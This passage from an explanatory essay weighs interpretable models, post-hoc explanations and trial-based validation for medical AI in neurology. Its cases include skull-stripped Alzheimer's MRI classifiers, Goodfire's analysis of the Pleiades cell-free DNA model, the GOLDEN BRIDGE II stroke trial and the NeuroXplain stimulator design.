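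The heatmaps for the brain-only scans were brightest along the outline of the brain, where stripping leaves a sharp edge between tissue and empty background. The team also measured how closely the other networks' heatmaps correlated with these. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the black-and-white brain-only scans but 0.13 for the ordinary whole-head scans, so the whole-head network apparently relied on other parts of the image.

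Changing the inputs was as informative here as the heatmaps. A bright outline could mean that the network used the shape of the brain or the texture of the cortex just inside the edge, and a heatmap cannot separate the two. The black-and-white scans showed that a network can work without the texture, but each black-and-white network was trained from scratch, so its accuracy does not prove that the original network ignored texture. The similarity between the heatmaps connects the two findings if the heatmaps accurately reflect what the networks compute, which critics of these methods dispute.

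Tinauer and colleagues call the result shortcut learning and compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. The comparison is only partly fair, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, which makes the brain's outline somewhat relevant to the disease. But the outline also depends on where the software cut, and brains shrink in healthy ageing too. The artificial edge was also not essential. With a high threshold, black-and-white scans of the whole head reached 78%, and the heatmaps for that threshold included the fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, both of which doctors already examine for signs of Alzheimer's. The team concludes more broadly that the networks respond to strong contrast, whether it comes from anatomy or from preprocessing.

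The results on the Austrian scans are stronger evidence that something was wrong. The network trained on stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while the one trained on whole heads stayed at about 72%, so stripping lost nearly all of its advantage. The team found that the stripping software had produced systematically different brain volumes in the Austrian and ADNI scans, despite identical processing steps, and suggested this as a cause. Other causes are possible because the Austrian patients and the healthy Austrians came from two separate studies.

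A hospital could have found this drop in accuracy by testing the network on its own patients, without using any explanation method. The heatmaps and altered scans helped suggest why accuracy fell and what a developer might change. Tinauer and colleagues recommend that developers routinely check how sensitive a model is to preprocessing before clinical use, and that future studies try quantitative MRI, which measures physical properties of tissue.

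### Searching a model for a new sign of Alzheimer's

The best-known attempt at discovery in this field involves a blood test. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, built a model called Pleiades that reads these fragments and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) report that the largest version has 7 billion parameters, that the training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, or units of sequence, and that the model detects Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with high accuracy. The biotechnology magazine GEN gives an 89% "success rate" for early-stage disease, rising to 97% when doctors add protein markers, but does not define the term.

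Prima Mente could not tell which signals the model was using, so it brought in Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting AI models. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, identifying the signals mattered because there were thousands of candidates, laboratory time was limited, and Prima Mente wanted to move towards regulatory approval.

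Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an Alzheimer's classifier trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. A network called Pleiades turns each DNA fragment into a list of numbers. A second network combines the lists for each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a single prediction for the person.

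Goodfire first trained small models, called probes, to each recover one known property from the lists. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This shows that the lists contain the information, though the classifier may not use it.

To find out what the classifier uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list x as a combination of learned patterns:

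x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, and each f, called a feature, measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes the sum to match the original list while keeping nearly all features at zero for any one fragment. Because so few features are nonzero at a time, each tends to represent a single property, which researchers can then try to identify. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that offers the same technique for other DNA models, presents it as an initial step, not a validated tool for biological discovery.

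Researchers have also used the technique to study Parkinson's disease, which affects speech. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) applies it to a model that detects the disease from voice recordings, partly because ordinary heatmaps of sound tend to be noisy and scattered. The model depended largely on how quickly the mix of frequencies changed, and how noise-like the sound was, in low-energy parts of the recording.

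In Pleiades, Goodfire traced the classifier's output back to the features and found that nine of them accounted for most of its performance. All nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire next asked whether fragment length would work without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measures for a training group of 81 people, so some were likely to match the diagnoses by chance. To reduce this risk, Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only the 11 measures chosen in at least 90 of them. It put these into a logistic regression, which multiplies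 each measure by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It then tested this model, and similar ones built from other signals, on 25 people from a separate group.

| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
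| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three signals, but a sample of 25 people is very small. Its interval runs from barely better than chance to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation. The result is a reason to study fragment length further, but it does not establish that length is the better marker. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes this work as the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks), but the result is only weak support for that description.

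Goodfire's work ended with a readable model of eleven measurements, the kind Rudin wants developers to look for. But Goodfire chose to look at fragment length because of what it had found inside a model with 7 billion parameters. A developer could therefore accept Rudin's rule for the test used on patients and still use a black box to decide what that test should measure.

### Whether the marker holds up in patients

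Goodfire acknowledges that an explanation of the model cannot show whether fragment length reflects Alzheimer's itself or how researchers collected the blood. Fragment lengths change easily. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on these fragments, describes a study in which the share of short fragments in healthy people's blood rose half an hour after a meal and had fallen by the two-hour mark. Collection tubes and the way a laboratory spins the sample can also distort the measurements. If the patients had given blood at a different time of day from the healthy volunteers, a model could separate the two groups without detecting any disease. Goodfire tried to limit such effects by ranking each person's measurements against one another instead of using absolute lengths, but this would not remove an effect that changed some regions more than others.

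Fragment patterns may also reflect illness in general. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,576 people and found changes in many conditions, including vascular and autoimmune disease, although they report that the changes differed between diseases. Goodfire's final classifier did no better than chance when tested on people with Parkinson's (AUROC 0.51), which suggests that it does not respond to every disease that destroys brain cells. But an older patient at a memory clinic may well have heart disease or diabetes, and the Parkinson's test does not show how those conditions would affect the classifier's results.

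Other research on fragment length in Alzheimer's is mixed. The same review cites an earlier exploratory study, so the idea was not entirely new. In that study, patients had less DNA than healthy older people at two typical fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs (the units of DNA length). *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* reports a median length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that could easily be chance. This does not contradict Goodfire's finding, because its measures come from particular regions of the genome and could differ even when the overall median does not. According to the archive record for a larger dataset, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people, but the record gives no accuracy figure.

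Nobody appears to have confirmed Goodfire's marker in a larger group of patients. Goodfire wrote in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way, and it promises a publication in its account for customers. Neither Goodfire nor Prima Mente seems to have released the results by early December 2026. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, includes no Alzheimer's result. GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. That study could show whether the full model helps classify patients, but it would not by itself show that fragment length is the reason.

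Blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins are much further along. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's blood test could bring highly accurate diagnosis into everyday clinical care* (2026) describes interim results from 1,310 Swedish patients with dementia or milder impairment. Family doctors who saw the results of one such test diagnosed about 90% of their patients correctly, roughly the same rate as specialists, and changed their diagnosis in about a third of cases. The test measures amyloid beta and phosphorylated tau, proteins that scientists had linked to the disease long before anyone trained a model on blood samples.

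## The case for tested performance instead of explanation

The Swedish blood-test study measured whether doctors diagnosed more patients correctly once they had the result. A third group of researchers thinks patients are owed this kind of evidence. They would let a hospital use a model nobody understands if good tests show that it is reliable. They would reject even a fully understandable model if it lacked such tests or did worse in them than the alternatives.

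### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI expect medicine to resemble structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors seldom know that much about a disease. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

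London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

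Deep brain stimulation is a neurological example. Surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease for over 25 years by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, yet *Clinical utility of evoked potentials for programming subthalamic deep brain stimulation* describes the exact mechanism as poorly understood. Scientists first thought the current worked like a reversible lesion, silencing overactive cells. According to *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation*, that account came from simple local models, and the mechanism is still only partly understood. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential synaptic depression mediates the therapeutic effect of deep brain stimulation*, propose that the current activates the fibres entering the nucleus but inhibits the cells inside it, because it weakens excitatory signals more than inhibitory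 ones. Doctors could test the treatment without settling this debate, and *Clinical Utility of GBA Genotyping Prior to Deep Brain Stimulation* counts six randomised trials that compared stimulation of the nucleus with the best medical therapy.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to black-box AI. A clinician who adjusts a stimulator can watch whether the patient's stiffness eases and change the settings if it doesn't, but a doctor who receives a wrong dementia label from a model may see no sign of the mistake that day. The example therefore supports black-box AI only if somebody tests the AI as strictly as those trials tested the stimulator.

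London also argues that choosing a readable model over a more accurate one can harm patients. Suppose a black box catches 930 of 1,000 patients with seizures and a readable model catches 900. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 30 more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses. Rudin's rule would also permit the black box here, and the two differ more in what they presume. Rudin expects that a search will usually turn up an equally good readable model, while London sees no clear value in readability when a model tracks associations rather than causes.

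London also reinterprets the asthma case. The model correctly predicted that these patients, given the extra care they usually receive, had a low risk of dying from pneumonia. It would have been dangerous only if doctors had used it to decide who needed that care, a use nobody had tested. London would therefore restrict a model to the decisions for which it has passed tests. This is persuasive, but someone still has to notice that predicting risk under usual care differs from deciding who needs that care, and in this case people noticed by reading the model.

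### Trusting an algorithm nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a doctor may believe an opaque system. They first object to post-hoc explanations, such as a heatmap meant to show how a network classified a scan. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, but the software that drew it is also complicated and needs its own explanation, and so on without end.

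The objection has little force against a points score like 2HELPS2B, which a doctor can add up without a second program. Durán and Jongsma respond much more briefly to interpretable models, asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI at all. ProtoPMed-EEG's results make that doubt harder to sustain.

Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and a co-author, Formanek, first developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In symbols,

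P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far).

Imagine two algorithms that have each classified 20 EEGs correctly, one because it detects seizures well and the other by luck. Their records are identical, but only the first gives a doctor good reason to trust the twenty-first result. A high score is therefore not enough, and Durán and Jongsma list four indicators that can separate the two cases:

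- Verification and validation compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use shows how similar systems and methods have performed.
- Expert knowledge lets specialists judge the system and its results.

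More indicators can be added to the list. *Response to our reviewers* (2021) accepts a critic's suggestion to include measures of how uncertain a model is about each output. The original paper also counts transparency as an indicator, and one passage calls it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism does not require it. It is more defensible to treat inspecting the model's inner workings as one more piece of evidence.

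Durán and Jongsma do not think an algorithm's reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, the philosophers Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) emphasize this difference between being justified in a belief and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

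### False reassurance about one patient

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a more practical case in 2021. Cinà, Röber and colleagues, who disagree with them, summarise it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). In their summary, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but they can't show a doctor whether to believe its output for one patient. The doctor usually has no way to check whether the explanation makes sense for that case and falls back on intuition.

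A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlighting the hippocampus may assume that the model detected shrinkage there, but the map shows only the location. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues, in a *Science* article, call this false impression of knowing the model better "ersatz understanding".

Ghassemi argued in a 2020 talk that explanations can lead doctors to trust a model too much, a claim researchers have since tested in experiments. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi would instead tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. Auditors would use explanations to look for flaws and biases.

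Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If an explanation of a prediction from medical records cites body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor understands both and can judge whether they should matter. By this reasoning, a highlighted stretch of raw EEG would falsely reassure a neurologist more often than a highlighted "history of seizures" would. But an explanation that cites meaningful inputs can still misrepresent how the model made its prediction, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, claim only that post-hoc explanations remain useful, not that they are a "silver bullet".

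### What the position asks for in place of reasons

London argues that regulators should treat a model somewhat like a drug, with a stated use and a warning against untested uses. Evidence for the stated use should come from several kinds of testing.

The first is testing on patients the developers did not use, preferably at other hospitals. Performance can fall sharply even without a change of hospital. HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a system of five AI agents, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital, that looks for signs of cognitive decline in doctors' notes. Its sensitivity was 0.91 on the notes the team used to refine it and 0.62 on a separate set. The drop probably occurred because the team had fitted the system too closely to the first set, or because the second contained subtler cases. HealthDay attributes it to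 a change in how common the condition was, from half of the records to about a third, but sensitivity is calculated only from the true cases, so that change alone cannot lower it.

The labels were also part of the problem. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that experts reread the records on which the AI and the original reviewers disagreed, and sided with the AI in seven of the 16 cases it had supposedly missed. Anyone who relies on tests instead of explanations depends on the quality of the labels, which is often poor in neurology.

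Developers should also report results by subgroup, because an average can hide poor performance in one group. If a seizure detector catches 92% of 900 seizures in adults and 60% of 100 seizures in children, its overall sensitivity is (828 + 60) / 1,000, or about 89%. A children's ward that saw only the overall figure would greatly overestimate how well the detector works for its patients.

Prospective testing follows new patients as they arrive, so developers cannot choose convenient cases. Researchers may start in "shadow mode", in which the model makes predictions that the treating doctors do not act on. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* describes a planned study of this kind at three stroke centres. A researcher will enter each patient's data at three points during emergency care, and the model will predict the patient's condition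 after three months under each of four treatment options.

Shadow testing is safe, but it cannot show whether patients do better when doctors use the model. That requires a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a study across one healthcare region, found that key steps in care became significantly faster after hospitals adopted the tool, but clinical outcomes did not measurably improve. Measuring speed alone would have made the tool look successful, although the study may have missed a clinical benefit because it had no control group.

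Finally, hospitals have to keep checking a model after they adopt it. London asks for a plan to audit its performance and reassess its accuracy as clinical conditions change.

### A stroke system with a large trial behind it

Few AI tools in neurology have been tested in a trial as thoroughly as the system in Zhang, Ding and Jing's *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (2026). It analyses brain scans with AI, classifies the cause of a stroke and recommends treatment based on published evidence. The trial, called GOLDEN BRIDGE II, enrolled 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals to use the system or continue with usual care, so no doctor had to use its advice for some patients and disregard it for others.

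| Outcome | With the system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% (320 of 11,054) | 3.9% (416 of 10,549) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% (440 of 11,054) | 5.5% (576 of 10,549) |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |

A vascular event here means another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. After adjustment, the rate over three months was 26% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%). Doctors would have to treat about 95 patients with the system to prevent one event in that time. Bleeding, disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly between the groups.

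This is strong evidence that the whole package helped, and doctors can act on it without knowing how the network reads a scan. But it is weaker evidence that the network itself helped. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) describes the trial as open-label, meaning people knew which hospitals had the system, and reports that it tested several measures at once. Doctors in the intervention group received training, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*. The benefit may have come largely from reminders to follow guidelines, which are the most transparent part of the system. Several physicians who rated the trial doubted that the result would apply in other settings, and one expected such systems to help most where hospitals follow guidelines poorly.

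### Moving targets, rare failures and the question "why?"

A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model has to work with new scanners, software and kinds of patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection, Rupture-Risk Prediction, and Prognosis Evaluation* notes that differences between scanners and imaging protocols affect how well models find aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Developers may also update a model faster than anyone can test it. GOLDEN BRIDGE II, for example, enrolled its last patient in June 2023 and appeared in print in March 2026. Cinà and colleagues think an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a drug, because only trained specialists may operate one, and they must know enough about it to control the ways it can fail.

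London's answer is to test for those failures and establish before release the conditions under which accuracy breaks down. Such tests alone would have caught the skull-stripped network's loss of accuracy in Austria. This approach works well for EEG alarms, since experts can reread a sample of recordings every month. It works less well for dementia, where the correct diagnosis may take years to emerge or require an autopsy, so a model could make errors for a long time before monitoring detected them.

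Trials can also miss rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous error in n patients, the highest error rate p compatible with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. A clean record in 3,000 patients therefore cannot rule out one dangerous error per 1,000. A fault that harmed one stroke patient in 10,000 would have harmed about one of the 11,054 people treated with the Chinese system, and nobody could have picked that case out from 320 vascular events. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can expose an implausible model before a trial begins, and that developers can both test and explain their models rather than choose between the two.

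Ghassemi would agree about audits, and Durán and Jongsma also leave room for inspecting a model's inner workings. Supporters of testing object to accepting a less accurate model or a shorter trial in exchange for an explanation. They can also argue that a readable model may still fail in rare and unexpected ways, and that doctors learn about rare side effects of drugs mainly by monitoring large numbers of patients after approval. If a fault depends on an obvious shortcut, though, inspection could catch it before it harms patients.

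A patient told that a model has found Lewy body dementia will probably ask why, and "it is usually right" explains little. Durán and Jongsma respond that patients need to understand their options, with the risks and side effects of each, so that they can choose by their own values. A doctor can explain all of this without explaining the algorithm, just as doctors take responsibility for MRI scanners they do not fully understand. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say the doctor must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality.

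This answer works when the doctor has other evidence, such as the patient's hallucinations or a second scan, and can give their own reasons. If the model's output is the only evidence, the patient receives a probability and has little basis for questioning it. The answer also requires a doctor between the model and the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. Today's adaptive stimulators also act on their own, but they follow short rules that a clinician can read. A learned controller in the same implant would give no reasons for its actions, and no doctor would be there to supply them.

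## The case for explanations fitted to clinicians and patients

A neurologist who programs a brain stimulator, an engineer who repairs it and a patient who lives with it need to know different things about it. Laura Schopp, Marcello Ienca and colleagues, based mainly at the Technical University of Munich, therefore ask who needs to understand what about such a device, and how that person will use the knowledge. They see little point in asking whether the device is explainable in general.

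They would accept a black box with post-hoc explanations, and they agree with London that doctors often trust treatments nobody fully understands. But they don't think good test results are enough. They think that if a clinician cannot say why an algorithm recommended a treatment, the clinician cannot take proper responsibility for it and the patient cannot properly consent to it.

### What makes an explanation clinically meaningful

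*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called clinically meaningful explainability, which a system meets if clinicians and patients can interpret its explanations, relate them to clinical reasoning and act on them. They should then have good grounds for trusting the system, making decisions about care and holding someone accountable. An explanation succeeds if it supports sound judgement and the patient's wellbeing, so a partial account could meet the standard where a full printout of the model's parameters might not.

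An AI system that recommends the first stimulation settings for a patient with Parkinson's disease could give only the strength, pulse width and frequency of the current. A clinically meaningful explanation would also include which of the patient's data led to those settings, how similar settings had previously affected movement and side effects, and the relevant published research and safety considerations. Much of this is evidence about the treatment rather than the model's reasoning, so the position is closer to London's than the word "explainability" suggests.

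The standard has three parts:

- The clinical part requires explanations in terms doctors already use. An adaptive stimulator should show how a change in a brain rhythm relates to the patient's movement or side effects, and a doctor should be able to take this in during a busy clinic.
- The technical part requires fidelity. Producing the explanation must also not make the model less accurate, less stable or slower, which matters in an implant that responds within a fraction of a second.
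- The ethical part requires that clinicians can justify their decisions and that patients know whether a person, a machine or both made them.

The technical part is the hardest to satisfy. Schopp and colleagues suggest feature attributions, or a simpler model that runs alongside the black box and imitates it. Both are approximations, so Rudin's objection fully applies to them. For the ethical part, Schopp and colleagues want regulators to define the minimum explanation needed for informed consent and for investigating an injury, but they don't propose that minimum themselves.

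These requirements can also conflict. A summary short enough for a clinic appointment may leave out what an investigator needs after a patient has been hurt. Schopp and colleagues propose that the system vary the depth of its explanations, giving the clinician a quick visual summary, the regulator a full audit trail and the patient a short rationale.

### How rarely closed-loop studies explain their models

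Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, searched five databases in January 2025 for studies of closed-loop devices that used AI or other complex algorithms. Besides stimulators, they included brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for devices such as a robotic hand. Only 14 of the 161 qualifying studies (9%) used any explanation method, and nine of those 14 concerned deep brain stimulation.

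| Method | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (a ranking of the inputs) | 6 | Finding that factors such as age and body mass index help predict complications of stimulator surgery |
| SHAP | 4 | Identifying the inputs that say most about the severity of obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Feature relevance (a similar ranking) | 2 | Telling from brain signals whether a Parkinson's patient is on or off medication |
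| Grad-CAM | 1 | Showing which of 64 channels mattered most to a brain-computer interface |
| Generative causal explanation | 1 | Looking for a biomarker in patients receiving stimulation for depression |

The 9% figure probably understates how many of these systems a person could follow. Thirty of the studies used linear discriminant analysis, which relies on a weighted sum of the inputs. Anyone can read the weights, so researchers need a separate explanation method less, and most of these studies counted as having none. The review also left out simple threshold controllers like the one in today's approved Parkinson's stimulator. However, 52 studies used convolutional networks, which nobody can understand just by reading the weights.

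Most of the 161 studies were also far from routine care. Sixty-three involved healthy people, and 53 had samples of fewer than five. Researchers at that stage may reasonably want to know whether a device works before designing explanations for its future users.

Some barriers are technical. Four studies stressed that devices must decode brain signals in real time, and five described implants' limited memory, battery power or computing capacity. Another four proposed moving the computation to the cloud, which would put brain data at greater risk. These limits are a serious obstacle only if someone needs the explanation while the device is acting. If a neurologist reads it at an appointment weeks later, a hospital computer could calculate it from the recorded data.

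Eight studies pointed out that the disease is often as poorly understood as the algorithm, a further barrier that would remain even with unlimited computing power. If a feature attribution shows that a model of obsessive-compulsive disorder relied on activity in a certain circuit, a psychiatrist learns little unless someone knows what that activity does. Schopp and colleagues add that most current explanation methods serve developers who want to improve a model. Many authors promise that explanations will increase clinicians' trust, but the review found little clarity about how.

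### What 20 clinicians asked for

For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), Schopp, Starke and Ienca interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists between August 2024 and January 2025. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average. The table shows how many clinicians raised each point.

| Point raised | Clinicians (of 20) |
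|---|---|
| Strongest concerns were about the system's outputs, including safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| Saw little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm or number of layers | 9 |
| Wanted charts or summary statistics describing the training data | 9 |
| Thought AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| Stressed clear safety limits on what the system can do | 7 |
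| Accepted that models are opaque and were open to using them anyway | 6 |
| Doubted that training data capture the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Raised formal explanation methods without prompting | 3 |

One clinician said, "I don’t know whether I need to understand what the AI model is doing." Several compared AI to conventional deep brain stimulation, which doctors also use without fully understanding. Another clinician thought engineers needed to understand the system to repair it and decide when to retire it.

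These clinicians mostly wanted transparency. A neurologist whose Parkinson's patient has balance problems but little tremor wants to know whether the developers trained the model on similar patients, and the maker can answer without revealing how the model works. The clinicians also worried about risks such as a device changing the stimulation while a patient is driving, and several wanted fixed limits that no algorithm could exceed. Engineers can build and test these limits without understanding the model's internal workings.

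The interviews also help explain why ordinary explanation methods work poorly for stimulators. Cinà and colleagues defend explanations that cite inputs a doctor understands. But an implanted electrode records local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of nearby cells, which few clinicians are trained to read. Schopp and colleagues call this dual-layer opacity, since both the input and the algorithm are hard to understand. A SHAP value attached to a brain rhythm partly explains the algorithm but doesn't make the rhythm any easier to interpret. A useful explanation would also have to relate the rhythm to the patient's stiffness or mood.

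### The hormone that stood in for a drug

One of the 20 had worked with a start-up on a model in which a hormone level was a statistically significant predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level was a proxy for a drug that only very sick patients received. The model had apparently learned which patients doctors already considered very ill, rather than anything about how the hormone affects the disease.

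Such a model could still score well in tests at the same hospital, since very sick patients tend to have worse outcomes. It might fail at a hospital that gave the drug earlier or used a different one. A doctor who took the finding at face value might also try to correct the hormone level, which would not help the patient if the level only reflected the drug.

Schopp and colleagues use the case to argue that outputs must make clinical sense. The case is also some evidence against the view of the clinicians who saw little value in knowing how a model works. A data scientist had checked which inputs mattered, and a doctor who knew the drug saw the result; neither would have found the problem alone. A hospital would still need this kind of inspection, but it could leave the work to a few specialists.

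### NeuroXplain, a design for a Parkinson's stimulator

Schopp and colleagues turn their standard into a design called NeuroXplain. They add it to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, an investigational stimulator that lets researchers record brain activity and configure their own stimulation algorithms. It detects brain states with a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of eight inputs with a threshold:

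w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ > threshold

This detector's eight weights can be read without a post-hoc method, so it is already close to what Rudin recommends. Neurologists mainly lack an understanding of what the inputs mean and what effect the output is likely to have, and the design concentrates on these.

The clinician would use a dashboard that shows brain signals with their recording times, the patient's activity, the current stimulation settings and, where available, data from other devices that detect symptoms. The clinician can compare beta power with the patient's rigidity. Beside each AI recommendation, the dashboard shows whether clinical evidence supports it, how well it should work and what side effects it might have.

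A technician would use the same dashboard to switch between models, view their outputs as curves or tables and change their parameters. The software checks the quality of incoming data, and excludes and logs readings from a failing sensor. Schopp and colleagues also want technicians to apply methods that try to separate causes from correlations, and suggest that a large language model could put the results into ordinary language. Someone would then also have to check the language model's output against the original analysis.

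Recommendations take effect only if the clinician approves them at a routine appointment. The software records whether the clinician's choice matches the AI's. If it doesn't, the clinician picks a reason from a set list and can add an explanation. The software stores the disagreement with the input data and the model's parameters, so technicians can reproduce the case and use it for retraining. Clinicians can also label a recommendation "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant". An audit trail keeps both the recommendation and the override, which would help establish who decided what if a patient came to harm.

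Patients see much less. Their handheld programmer shows the state of the therapy in plain language. They can turn sensors on or off, reduce their intensity where the device allows it, or switch off the whole device. The system records changes to the sensors because data from those periods may be missing or altered. Schopp and colleagues think that, depending on their condition, patients should not have to choose the type of stimulation. The off switch gives patients control without requiring them to understand the algorithm, but those whose stiffness returns within minutes of switching off may not feel they have much choice.

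NeuroXplain is only a design. The published image of its dashboard shows dummy data, and the paper reports no trial with clinicians or patients. The paper also discloses that Schopp works for Boston Consulting Group, which funded Schopp's doctoral scholarship, and that Ienca sits on the ethics board of a company that makes EEG earbuds.

The override log looks the same for a neurologist who accepts every recommendation without looking as for one who independently reaches the same answer each time. Retraining on these records could therefore reinforce the model's mistakes. A trial should examine this weakness. To address it, clinicians could enter their own choice for a sample of patients before they see the AI's.

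The design also gives little information about what the device does between appointments. Schopp and colleagues want a human supervisor involved in any adjustment to stimulation, but a closed-loop stimulator is built to make adjustments without waiting for a supervisor. Clinicians can approve the rules and limits in advance and review a log afterwards. The fixed safety limits that seven of the interviewed clinicians asked for would protect the patient better than a dashboard while the device is making adjustments.

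### What patients want

The two Munich papers differ on how much patients need explanations. The design paper states that patients need them more than clinicians do, because patients see opaque AI as undermining their autonomy and consent. But one clinician interviewed for the other paper said that the AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. The interviews included no patients, so they cannot settle the question.

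Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett (2026), in *AI in Neurological Health Care*, asked 15 people in Ireland more general questions. Eleven had a neurological condition and four had an affected relative. In two online focus groups, participants talked mostly about faster diagnosis, better treatment and relief for overstretched services. One parent had waited ten years for a son's diagnosis. The group's main worries were the state of Ireland's health data, harm from AI, and doctors losing skills by relying on it. Participants supported AI in clinical decisions provided it was strictly regulated and supervised by humans.

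The six main themes did not include explanation of a model's reasoning, though it may have come up within them. Bedenik and colleagues chose the themes by how often participants mentioned them, but people seldom ask for something they have never seen. The participants also watched a short video called "How AI Can Make Healthcare Better" beforehand, which may have contributed to their optimism.

Larger surveys of the general public also show that people strongly want a doctor involved. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a survey of 5,330 US adults. About 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, but only 9% would want it to decide without a doctor's review. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that US adults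 were more likely to choose medical AI that performed better and had approval from the Food and Drug Administration. These findings suggest that many patients would accept a competent doctor and an official approval in place of understanding the model themselves, although they may still want explanations.

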